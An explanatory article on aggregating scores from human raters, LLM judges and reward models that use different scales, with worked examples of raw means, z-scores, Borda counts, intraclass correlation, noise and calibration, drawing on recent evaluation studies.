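# Combining Evaluators That Disagree: Ranks, Win Rates and Calibrated Scores

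## The problem: evaluators who use different scales

Combining evaluators means turning several judgments of the same items into one result, such as a ranking, a winner or a grade. Two teachers who mark the same essay have to do this, as does a conference chair who receives several referees' scores. AI developers do it daily because they want to know which of a model's answers people would prefer but cannot ask people about every one. An evaluator, or judge, is anything that rates or compares items, and a panel is a set of evaluators whose judgments of the same items are combined. A 7 from one evaluator may not mean the same thing as a 7 from another. When the evaluators also disagree about which items are better, the method of combining their scores can by itself determine the winner.

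### Who judges, and in what form

Human raters are the oldest kind of evaluator and usually the slowest. Developers now also give a language model the item and an instruction, such as to rate it from 1 to 10, and the model writes back a score. They also train reward models, which output one number predicting how much people would prefer a response. The points on a reward model's scale have no labels, and two reward models can differ in both offset and spread. For this reason, *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate responses, rescales each reward model's outputs before combining them.

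Giving evaluators the same scale does not help much. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1000. On average, Meta's Llama 3.3 marked 30 points above the humans and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below them. That is a spread of 219 points in severity, meaning how low an evaluator tends to score items of the same quality. The twelve models' correlations with the human marks were similar (.47 to .56), because adding a constant to all of a judge's scores does not change the correlation. On English essays each marked by two trained people, the two people's averages differed by about 1% of the score range and the models' by 15–33%. This comparison favours the people because it sets the highest and lowest of eleven models against only two people. On a matched measure of spread, the models were still 8 to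 15 times as far apart as the people.

Verdicts given in words have the same problem. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs on a classification task and found that all were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. But on near-agreement items, leniency ranged from 0% for some models, including GPT-5.5, to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

An evaluator can report a score, which puts one item on a scale, or a comparison, which names the better of two items or calls a tie. Any set of scores implies a set of comparisons, but a language model's direct comparisons do not always match the ones its scores imply. *TrustJudge* (2025) calls a judge inconsistent on a pair when its scores and its direct comparison conflict, including when it gives equal scores but picks a winner. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5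 both score and directly compare the items in 7,000 pairs. The scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs and the direct comparisons on 3.9%, so more than half the pairs were inconsistent by that definition.

The extra verdicts carried information in Landesberg's data: where the scores tied and the reference labels did not, the comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found contrary evidence with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, whose scores for two responses differed on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, with no significant difference overall. Both models still named winners, and on many questions they named a different winner when asked again. A forced comparison can evidently recover a difference that coarse scoring hid or produce a false one, and repeating the question is an easy first step in telling which has happened.

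### What survives a change of scale

Wang and Shah (2018) model the scale problem in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. Item *i* has a true quality *xᵢ*, and evaluator *j* reports the score *fⱼ(xᵢ)*, where *fⱼ* is an unknown miscalibration function. They assume only that *fⱼ* strictly increases, so each evaluator gives better items higher scores. A lenient reviewer might use only the range from 0.6 to 1 while a strict one uses only 0 to 0.4. Or one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9. Subtracting a constant could align the first pair of reviewers but not the second.

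How much one can do with the scores depends on how irregular these functions may be. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) argued that a statistic suits a scale only if it remains valid under every change that preserves the scale's meaning. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and unit sizes. "This rise was three times that one" is therefore true in both or in neither, while "twice as hot" can be true in one and false in the other. Stevens considered one scale at a time, but a panel has as many scales as evaluators, and each can change separately.

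If evaluators differ only by a shift, *fⱼ(x) = x + bⱼ*, and every evaluator scores every item, then adding up raw scores keeps the items in the right order, because a strict judge lowers every total by the same amount. Stretching all the evaluators' scores by the same factor doesn't change the order either. The same issue arises when economists add up different people's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that such sums need a common unit but not a common zero.

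If each evaluator also has its own stretch, *fⱼ(x) = aⱼx + bⱼ*, adding raw scores no longer works, because the evaluator with the largest *aⱼ* counts most. The relative sizes of the gaps within one evaluator's scores stay the same. The usual fix is to convert each score to a z-score by subtracting that evaluator's mean, which cancels the shift, and dividing by that evaluator's standard deviation, which cancels the stretch.

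If *fⱼ* may be any increasing function, gaps between scores lose their meaning too, and only the order remains. Wang and Shah dispute what they describe as a common belief that the ranking is then the only useful information. An item's rank is its position in one evaluator's order. The Borda count gives an item one point for each item below it in that order, summed over evaluators. The win rate is the share of comparisons with other items that an item wins. If every evaluator compares every pair without ties, the Borda count and the win rate are proportional. When comparisons are missing, they can stop being proportional, and analysts then often fit a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their latent strengths.

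Real evaluators do not always differ by a constant amount. Sunkavalli checked whether the models' severity varied with the quality of the essay. On two of four English essay sets the models were harsher towards better essays, on one there was no such pattern, and on the last they were harsher towards worse ones. Adding a single constant to the scores cannot correct for severity that varies with quality. Stevens conceded that means of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, but warned that they mislead to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

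### Four answers, three winners

Judge A scores four answers to the same question, P, Q, R and S, from 0 to 100. Judge B scores them from 1 to 10, and reward model C scores them on an unbounded scale.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Reward model C | Raw mean | Summed z-scores | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 1 | 1.5 | **30.8** | −0.62 | 4 |
| Q | 60 | 8 | 2.0 | 23.3 | 1.11 | **7** |
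| R | 50 | 7 | 4.5 | 20.5 | **2.20** | 6 |
| S | 20 | 4 | 1.0 | 8.3 | −2.69 | 1 |

P has the highest raw mean, although B puts it last and C puts it third. A's scores span 70 points, B's span 7 and C's span 3.5, so the raw mean reproduces A's order. Dividing A's scores by five, as if A had marked out of 20, makes Q win with a total of 22, against 21.5 for R and 20.5 for P. Dividing them by ten instead makes R win, with 16.5 against 16 for Q. The winner changes even though no evaluator has changed an opinion. The evaluator who uses the widest scale has the most influence on a raw sum, and the width of that scale may be an accident of the prompt.

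Z-scores put the three evaluators on a common scale. A's scores have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 25, B's have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.74, and C's have a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.35 (these are population standard deviations, which divide by four, not three). R's z-scores are −0.20 from A, 0.73 from B and 1.67 from C, which sum to about 2.20. Q's are 0.20, 1.10 and −0.19, which sum to about 1.11. R scores higher even though A and B both modestly prefer Q, because C's preference for R is larger than their two margins combined.

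Whether R should win on z-scores depends on whether C's 4.5 reflects a much better answer, which is real information, or merely a miscalibration function that stretches the top of C's scale, which is an artefact. Replacing the 4.5 with 2.1 leaves C's order unchanged, but Q then wins with about 2.09 against 1.56 for R.

Ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores. Q comes second for A, first for B and second for C, which gives it 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 Borda points. R comes third, second and first, for 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Q also beats P and R by two evaluators to one and S by three to none, so it wins seven of nine comparisons, about 78%. But B prefers Q to R by only one point, and in the ranks this cancels C's preference for R over Q, which is 2.5 points on a scale where the other three answers lie within one point of each other. As Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) note in *VOTE'N'RANK*, the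 Borda rule assumes that every step in the order is equal, whether between first and second or between second and third.

In the table, A ranks P first and B ranks it last, and no rescaling can remove that disagreement. If both judges' scores were increasing functions of one true quality, their rankings would match. So at least one judge is making errors, or the two are judging different things.

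### Why no method is neutral

*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof that if a rule must order two answers using only the scores of those two answers, knowing that each evaluator is off by only a shift and a stretch is no more useful than knowing each evaluator's order. This complicates the use of z-scores, which seem a sensible compromise between raw scores and ranks.

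A's scores for P and Q are 90 and 60. An increasing function might change them to 51 and 50, and the straight line *x*/30 + 48 makes the same change. A line can match any increasing function on two scores, because two points determine a line, and it slopes upward because the function increases. A rule that is unaffected by separately shifting and stretching each evaluator's scores must therefore also be unaffected by applying a separate increasing function to each evaluator's scores.

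So the extra information about P and Q in the summed z-scores comes from R and S, which help set the means and standard deviations. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the order of two items not depend on which other items are present. The Borda count violates it too, because the difference in points between two answers depends on how many other answers are ranked between them.

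A better rule for combining judgments cannot solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved for rankings and Amartya Sen extended to scores when each evaluator's scale can be shifted and stretched separately. With three or more items, no rule can produce a consistent ranking from every possible set of judgments, respect unanimous preferences, satisfy independence and also prevent any one evaluator from dictating the result. If the scores share a common unit, adding them meets all these conditions. Anyone combining a panel's judgments therefore has to establish a common unit or give up one of the conditions, which in practice is usually independence.

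### What the result is for, and who might distort it

Which of the three winners is right depends partly on how the result will be used. In best-of-K selection, a developer draws K candidate responses to a prompt and keeps the one that scores highest, so only the order within that prompt matters. Landesberg found that one judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across 5,000 prompts, but only 0.27 within prompts. Selecting responses by those scores captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts where the candidates were all good or all bad, and that agreement doesn't help a developer choose among them.

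The choice of aggregation rule can change the full ranking even when it doesn't change the winner. Rofin and colleagues treated the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the competing systems as candidates. On GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark with 30 systems, every rule they compared put the same system first. But the Borda order had a rank correlation of only 0.41 with the order by mean score, and the human baseline rose by up to 13 places depending on the rule. On GLUE's harder successor, three of the rules also changed the winner.

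Severity does the most damage when a use needs an absolute level, such as a pass mark. With a threshold of 600 out of 1000, 56% of all the essays in Sunkavalli's study passed on the human marks but failed on those of the most severe cheap model. Ranks and z-scores don't help, because both discard the level. R's total of 2.20 shows that it did well against P, Q and S, but all four may be bad answers.

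When the combined number serves as a training signal, the size of the gaps matters again because it affects how strongly training pushes the model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) normalizes each of its three rewards separately before adding them, so that none dominates because of its scale.

It also matters who would gain from a distorted result. An evaluator with a favourite may have reason to misreport its ranking. Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, this can happen with any rule that picks a single winner from any set of rankings when at least three items could win, unless one evaluator dictates the outcome. With such a rule, an evaluator can sometimes get a result it prefers by misreporting. In the example, R would win the Borda count if C ranked Q last. A team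 that runs its own three reward models has little reason to fear this kind of misreporting. Its risk comes from the systems under evaluation and the people who build them, who can distort the result without intending to. *SCORE* (2025), a method for generating audio, combines two rewards because generation under a single reward over-adapts to that reward and loses overall quality.

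## Finding out how the evaluators disagree

P, Q and R can each win because judges A, B and C differ in several ways at once. It helps to separate these differences before choosing a method, because correcting one does not correct another.

### Level, spread, order and noise

The difference between two evaluators' mean scores measures how far they differ in level, or severity. The ratio of their standard deviations measures how far they differ in spread. Two evaluators can also rank the items differently. Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation applied to ranks, is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. An evaluator can also give the same item different scores on repeated runs, and the variance of those scores measures this noise.

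The intraclass correlation (ICC) covers several of these at once. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as the sum of an overall mean, the item's distance from that mean, a constant bias belonging to the evaluator, and a remainder. Let *I* be the variance due to the items, *L* the variance due to the evaluators' levels and *E* the variance of the remainder. There are then two coefficients:

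- absolute agreement = *I* / (*I* + *L* + *E*)
- consistency = *I* / (*I* + *E*)

The agreement and consistency coefficients differ only in *L*, so a consistency well above the agreement indicates that the evaluators score at different levels. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both in that case. Many papers call the agreement coefficient ICC(2,1) and the consistency coefficient ICC(3,1). Neither coefficient can detect an error that all the evaluators share, because such an error counts towards *I*.

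Suppose a fourth judge marks out of 100, as A does, and differs from A in a single respect:

| Difference from A | Scores for P, Q, R, S | Mean difference | Ratio of standard deviations | Spearman | Consistency | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points more severe | 70, 40, 30, 0 | −20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Half the spread | 72.5, 57.5, 52.5, 37.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P and Q swapped | 60, 90, 50, 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

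(In the last two rows the estimate of *L* is slightly negative and is set to zero in the table.) The name "consistency" is a little misleading. The judge with half the spread has exactly A's order but a consistency of only 0.80, because a difference in stretch is counted in the remainder.

The last row is ambiguous. The fourth judge may consistently prefer Q to P, or A itself might have produced those scores in another run. The remainder mixes an evaluator's consistent judgments of particular items with variation between runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which used three runs, points out that a single run cannot separate the two.

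### How much of a score is noise

*The Coin Flip Judge?* had each of its two judges score every response 50 times. About 55% of the variance in scores came from differences between questions and 45% from differences between repeats of the same question. The repeats had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a single score out of 10 had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The margin for the difference between two single scores is about ±1.7 points, several times the average gap between the responses.

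That 45% does not carry over to other tasks. The study deliberately paired good answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, and noise makes up a larger share of the variance when the items differ less. In Sunkavalli's audit, where the essays ranged from weak to strong, repeats accounted for only 7.8% of the variance. The other 55% is not necessarily quality, although *The Coin Flip Judge?* describes it that way, because a judge that makes the same mistake about a question 50 times also produces stable differences between questions.

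Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, helps some models more than others. At temperature 0, the share of comparisons that went against the model's own majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At the default temperature, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average. On the noisier half of the questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%.

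Sunkavalli measures how reproducible one judge's scores are with *φ(k) = V / (V + N/k)*, where *V* is the variance between essays, *N* the variance between repeats and *k* the number of runs averaged. With the panel's average figures, *φ* is 0.88 for one run and 0.96 for three. But changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1000, so severity barely depends on chance. Averaging more runs therefore makes a score more precise but doesn't correct for severity, which may leave the score 189 points too low.

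Another test, which needs no reference answers, is to show a judge two identical responses and ask which is better. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses "dark current" for any verdict other than a tie, after the signal a light sensor gives in darkness. If those verdicts mostly favour the response shown first, the judge has a position bias, and repeating the question in the same order will not remove it.

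### Whether judge A is the odd one out

A, B and C have each scored the four answers once, so their noise is unknown. They also use different units, so the gap between A's mean of 55 and B's of 5 does not show which of them is more severe. Their rankings can still be compared using Spearman's coefficient. For *n* items without ties, it is *1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))*, where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each item's two ranks. A ranks P, Q, R and S first to fourth, while B ranks them fourth, first, second and third. The differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so *D* is 12 and the coefficient is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. The same calculation gives 0.2 for A and C and 0.6 for B and C.

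This is only weak evidence that A is the unreliable judge. Four items have only 24 possible orders, and five of those correlate with B's order at 0.6 or higher, so a judge that ranked at random would agree with B at least as closely as C does about one time in five. The difference between −0.2 and 0.2 also depends on the choice of coefficient. Kendall's coefficient, which counts the pairs of items that two judges put in the same order and subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, is 0 both for A with B and for A with C.

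The case against A also depends entirely on P. Without P, A and B rank the other three answers identically, and C is the one that disagrees, with a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. Even a solid correlation between B and C would not show that they are right about P, since both may be penalizing something unrelated to quality. The sensible response is to read P again. Dropping A would be justified only with many more items and other evidence, such as preference cycles in A's own comparisons.

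### Same order, different numbers

In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a language model listed errors in summaries of mental health records and a human annotator decided which to uphold. The two error counts had a rank correlation of 0.77 but an absolute agreement of only 0.11, because the model reported on average 4.3 more errors per summary than the annotator upheld. In one summary, the model reported 100 errors and the annotator upheld five. The paper recommends using the model's ordering but not its counts. The rank correlation may overstate how reliable the ordering is, since the annotator was judging errors the model had already listed.

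Evaluators whose scores differ in spread can rank items similarly but disagree about the size of an improvement. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) had one person and an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate code that a tool had reconstructed from compiled files, before and after another language model made it more readable. The person's average score for overall usefulness rose from 3.00 to 4.25 out of 5, and the judge's rose from 1.30 to 4.75. Their rank correlation was 0.77, but the judge's improvement was 2.8 times as large. Adding a constant to the judge's scores would not change that ratio. Most of the difference came from the original code, which the judge rated far lower than the person did.

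Asjad does not claim that the judge is the one that is wrong. The person had no reverse-engineering experience and rated only 20 pairs, and their ratings of four repeated pairs had a rank correlation of only 0.80 with their earlier ones. The 0.77 correlation was also computed on the original and improved versions together, and both evaluators nearly always put these in the same order. Easy contrasts like that raise a correlation without showing that a judge can make finer distinctions. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) left two very easily separated answer sheets out of its agreement statistics for this reason.

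What looks like a difference of level can also turn out to be something worse. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, compared two systems that answer questions about 24 research papers. One retrieves passages from the papers, and the other browses a wiki that a language model compiled from them. Cochran preregistered the comparison, fixing the decision rules before any judge saw an answer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored 26 answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria:

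| Criterion | Gemini's mean minus GPT-5.4's | Spearman | Absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting findings across papers | +0.19 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Unified structure | +1.12 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Naming contradictory findings | +1.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Groundedness in the sources | +2.27 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On groundedness, the evaluators disagreed about which system was better. GPT-5.4 rated the retrieval system higher (7.00 against 6.31), while Gemini rated the wiki higher (9.69 against 8.15). Subtracting 2.27 points from all of Gemini's scores would leave the rank correlation at 0.04. An earlier version of the analysis had described the disagreement as mostly a difference in how high the evaluators scored overall. Cochran withdrew that claim, which is wrong for groundedness but defensible for structure, where the rank correlation is well above the agreement.

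Gemini consistently gave the wiki scores close to 10. Scores that close together are hard to rank, which may account for part of the low correlation, but it does not explain why the judges preferred different systems. On the three questions Cochran had chosen for the groundedness test, retrieval scored 0.67 points higher than the wiki when the two judges' scores were averaged, but 0.67 points lower on Gemini's scores alone. The preregistered prediction therefore passed on the average but would have failed on Gemini's scores. The judges agreed most on the criterion with the most concrete definition, though four criteria are too few to show that the definition was the reason.

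### Severity, halo and version drift

Severity is often treated as one number per judge. Sunkavalli's figures show how far that goes. Differences between judges' overall levels made up 16.7% of the variance in the essay scores, and a constant correction for each judge would remove them. Another 14.3% came from judges differing about particular essays, which no constant can remove. (Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model, which estimates essay quality and severity together, but plain averages put the judges in the same order of severity because every judge had marked every essay.)

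Severity can also depend on the criterion. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on customer-service calls. In the telecom calls, the average human score was four to six times the models' average for avoiding irreversible mistakes, but only about half of it for user experience. These averages do not show how well the evaluators agreed on any single call, but they rule out correcting each judge with one offset for all criteria.

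Models can seem to use a narrower range of scores than people do, even when they don't, if essays are grouped by the same human marks the models are compared with. On the Portuguese essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Some essays are in the weakest fifth because their human mark was too low by chance, and almost any second mark on those will be higher. The English results, which differed from one essay set to the next, avoid this problem because Sunkavalli grouped those essays by one trained person's mark and compared the models with a second person's.

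A judge that scores several criteria may let one general impression affect all of them, which is known as halo. Five sub-scores with a strong halo are closer to one judgment than to five. Sunkavalli's preregistered comparison suggested that the models had more halo than trained people, but the models had marked Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When both scored the same traits of the same English essays, the models had less halo than the people. The median residual correlation between a model's sub-scores was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on another, compared with 0.36 to 0.59 for the people. Sunkavalli regards the question as open. In a separate test on six cheap models, asking for each criterion in its own call cut the median from 0.31 to 0.16.

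All five model updates in the audit changed how severely the evaluator marked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would see its pupils' marks fall sharply even if their writing stayed the same. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 86%. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

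### Choosing a remedy

When the evaluators agree on order, rescaling their scores is enough. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) gives the example of a model that marks every student 0.3 points below the human consensus. Adding 0.3 to each of the model's marks corrects this. If the spread of scores also differs between evaluators, the scores need multiplying by a constant as well. When every evaluator has scored every item and their scores differ only in level, the difference needs correcting only for uses that depend on the absolute score, such as a pass mark.

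When noise dominates, the remedy is more runs, preferably on the items where the verdict is close, because noise in an average shrinks as runs accumulate. More runs do not reduce disagreement between judges over which system is better, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that adding test items does not reduce it either. Only adding judges does, and only if they are all trying to measure the same thing.

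In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners mark the same 15 Thai bar examination answers, each out of 10. One examiner's marks averaged 4.67 with a standard deviation of 2.90, and a second's averaged 6.33 with a standard deviation of 1.45. On those figures, the first examiner is harsher and uses more of the scale, so converting each examiner's marks to z-scores looks like the obvious fix.

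But just three answers account for 16 of the 25 points between the two examiners' totals. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading regulation does not specify how to mark that. The stricter examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. Without these answers, the correlation between the first two examiners rises from 0.61 to 0.88, and the gap between their means falls from 1.67 to 0.75.

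The three examiners' marks for the first of these answers average 5.3. The regulation reserves that range for correct answers with "acceptable" reasoning, but none of the examiners chose that category. One called the reasoning unusable and two called it good. Adding language models to the panel would not help, because none of the 26 that Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested reproduced the stricter reading, so they would outvote the examiner who applied it. Whoever is responsible for the regulation has to decide whether the citation is required, and the examiners can then mark those answers again.

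## Converting scores to a common scale

Evaluators' scores need converting before they are added, even when the evaluators measure the same thing. The simplest conversions use only each evaluator's own scores. In the table, *y* is a score, *mⱼ* and *sⱼ* are evaluator *j*'s mean and standard deviation, and each total is the sum of an answer's three converted scores.

| Conversion | Formula | P | Q | R | S |
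|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | *y − mⱼ* | **30.25** | 7.75 | −0.75 | −37.25 |
| Z-score | *(y − mⱼ) / sⱼ* | −0.62 | 1.11 | **2.20** | −2.69 |
| Min-max scaling | *(y − minⱼ) / (maxⱼ − minⱼ)* | 1.14 | 1.86 | **2.29** | 0.43 |
| Quantile mapping | A's score at the same rank | 160 | **210** | 200 | 90 |

Subtracting each evaluator's mean is enough if evaluators' scores differ only by a constant. Here it lowers every total by 62.25, so P still wins.

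Z-scores also remove differences in stretch. They are comparable between evaluators if each evaluator's scores rise linearly with quality and the sets of items they scored have the same average and spread of quality. But a single disputed answer can distort the z-scores of all the others. On Q, R and S, A's score is ten times B's, minus 20, so the two judges agree perfectly apart from scale. Yet Q's z-score is 0.20 from A and 1.10 from B, because the disputed answer, P, raises A's mean and lowers B's.

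Z-scores also magnify the judgments of an evaluator who barely distinguishes between items. If a judge gives 99 answers an 8 and one answer a 9, the 9 becomes a z-score of 9.95. If a judge spreads 100 scores evenly over the scale, the top score becomes a z-score of only about 1.7.

Min-max scaling sets each evaluator's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. This is right if scores rise linearly with quality and the evaluators' best items are equally good and their worst equally bad. Because the scaling depends only on the lowest and highest scores, one extreme score can distort the rest. If C had given R 45 instead of 4.5, C's contributions to P and Q would fall from 0.14 and 0.29 to 0.01 and 0.02, and C would in effect only raise R's combined score. Using the scale's stated minimum and maximum instead avoids this, but it doesn't correct for some evaluators being harsher than others, and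 a reward model's scale has no stated limits.

Quantile mapping can undo any increasing miscalibration function. It replaces a score *y* with the score at the same percentile of a reference set, *G⁻¹(Fⱼ(y))*, where *Fⱼ(y)* is the share of evaluator *j*'s scores at or below *y* and *G* is the corresponding function for the reference set. This requires the evaluator's items to have the same distribution of quality as the reference items. With A as the reference, each evaluator's favourite gets 90 and the rest get 60, 50 and 20. Only the order of each evaluator's scores matters, and Q wins whichever of the three evaluators supplies the reference. Quantile mapping cannot separate tied scores, and with few items each percentile depends on only one or two scores.

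### When evaluators see different items

Suppose two judges both score exactly as A does, but the first sees only P and Q and the second sees only R and S. The first gives P 90 and Q 60, a mean of 75. The second gives R 50 and S 20, a mean of 35, and so looks 40 points harsher. Shifting each judge's scores so that both means equal the overall average of 55 gives P and R 70 each, and Q and S 40 each. R now ties with P and beats Q, although both judges would have ranked R third. Z-scores have the same fault, since P and R both become 1 and Q and S both become −1.

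The size of the problem depends on how many items each evaluator sees. Suppose an organiser assigns items at random and evaluators differ only by a shift. Let *V* be the variance due to quality, *L* the variance due to severity and *T* the total variance of the scores, including noise. The squared correlation between raw scores and quality is *V/T*. Subtracting each evaluator's mean over *n* items changes it to *(1 − 1/n) · V/(T − L)*. This is an improvement only if severity's share of the variance, *L/T*, is greater than *1/n*.

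Severity made up 16.7% of the variance in Sunkavalli's essay scores, so the break-even point there is about six essays per judge. A language model that marks hundreds of randomly assigned essays is well past that point. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) reports that conference reviewers typically review one to six papers each, so they often aren't well past it. The paper quotes John Langford, program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, about that conference: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful."

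Langford's explanation was that the quality of the papers a reviewer receives varies much more than reviewers' tendencies do, which is the condition under which the formula predicts harm. This is one chair's remark, not a published experiment, but other papers partly base their pessimism on it. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) cite Langford's experience as part of their evidence that models of reviewer error have done poorly in real deployments.

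### Standardized scores in machine translation

Researchers often compare translation systems by averaging scores from many raters, so a system can score higher because its translations went to lenient raters. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested ways of preventing this. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators and repeatedly drew subsets to simulate smaller studies. They then measured the probability that every significant difference between systems in one simulated study would have the same direction in another.

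Assigning all systems' translations of a document to the same rater, so that a severe rater lowers every system's scores on that document, roughly doubled this probability for English–German compared with assigning translations without restriction. Z-scores also helped, but the gain was often small when raters already saw every system and had equal workloads. It was larger when the assignment was unbalanced. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend z-scores only "weakly". They measure stability, so a method that made the same mistake in every study would also score well.

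Ranking systems by z-score instead of raw average can change the order considerably. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) had crowd workers score ten German–English systems from 0 to 100. On written translations, LT22 came first by raw average and seventh by z-score. Online-W had a slightly lower raw average (74.16 against 74.36), but its z-scores were significantly higher. In the official 2022 data from the Conference on Machine Translation, Online-G came last of the ten by raw average and fourth by z-score.

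These reversals do not show which ranking is right. Standardizing corrected an error if LT22's translations happened to go to lenient workers, but introduced one if those workers gave high scores because they received better translations in general. Both kinds of score put the professional human translation last in the crowd experiment. Haq and colleagues attribute this to crowd workers' preference for literal translations, and rescaling each worker's scores cannot correct a preference that most workers share.

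Z-scores are nevertheless used in practice. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, applied them because annotators used different score ranges. Even so, they judged one Chinese–English annotator too unusual to keep and dropped that person's segments, leaving 220 of 377. They did not standardize side-by-side preferences, on the grounds that those scores could only run from −2 to 0. That reason is weak, because an annotator who often chooses "much worse" still has more influence than one who rarely does. A better reason is that an annotator's general severity cannot favour either translation when the same person compares both.

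### Using shared items to link evaluators

Evaluators who score different sets of items can still be compared if the sets overlap. If both copies of A had scored Q, both would have given it 60, and the apparent 40-point difference in severity would have disappeared. When scores have no noise, estimating a shift takes one shared item, and estimating a stretch as well takes two.

Suppose A had scored only P, Q and R, and B only Q, R and S. A gave Q 60 and R 50, while B gave Q 8 and R 7. One point on B's scale is therefore worth ten on A's, and the conversion is *10y − 20*. It converts B's 4 for S to 20, the score A gave S in the full example.

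The same conversion turns B's score of 1 for P into −10, but A gave P 90, so P makes a poor link. If P and Q had been the shared answers, the line would have sloped downwards, and the conversion would have reversed B's order. One disputed item can ruin a conversion based on only two shared items, so real panels need more than two.

*Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) gives the minimum overlap in reviewed items that a whole panel needs for calibration. Each reviewer starts as a separate group, and two groups merge whenever the sets of items they have reviewed share at least two items. Merging continues until no more groups can be combined. If each reviewer's scores are a linear function of true quality, without noise, the paper's calibration method is guaranteed to recover the true qualities, up to one overall shift and stretch, if and only if a single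 group ends up covering every item.

Real scores contain noise, so Tan and colleagues model evaluator *j*'s score for item *i* as *yᵢⱼ = fⱼ(xᵢ + εᵢⱼ)*, where *xᵢ* is the item's quality and *εᵢⱼ* is the evaluator's error in perceiving it. They choose the qualities and scoring functions that minimise the sum of *εᵢⱼ²*. The scoring function *fⱼ* can be a straight line or any increasing function.

Tan and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers and 1,000 reviewers, with five papers per reviewer. Selecting the top tenth by average raw score found 39% of the truly best papers, while the straight-line version of least-squares calibration found 80%. But they generated the scores from straight lines, so the simulation was built to satisfy the method's main assumption.

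The gain nearly disappeared on real peer grading from an algorithms course at the University of Hamburg. With the teaching assistants' average mark taken as the truth, raw averages identified 80.9% of the top half of submissions for one homework assignment. The straight-line version identified 82.2%, and the version that allowed any increasing function identified 78.5%. Two earlier calibration methods identified 80.3% and 79.4%, so three of the four calibration methods did slightly worse on this measure than raw averages.

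A more cautious approach corrects for severity only as far as the data support. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, model an assessor's score for a grant proposal as the overall average, plus the proposal's quality, plus the assessor's strictness or generosity, plus noise. Before seeing any scores, they assume that an assessor's typical deviation comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, on a scale from 1 to 6, so they expect about 95% of assessors to be within one point of the average.

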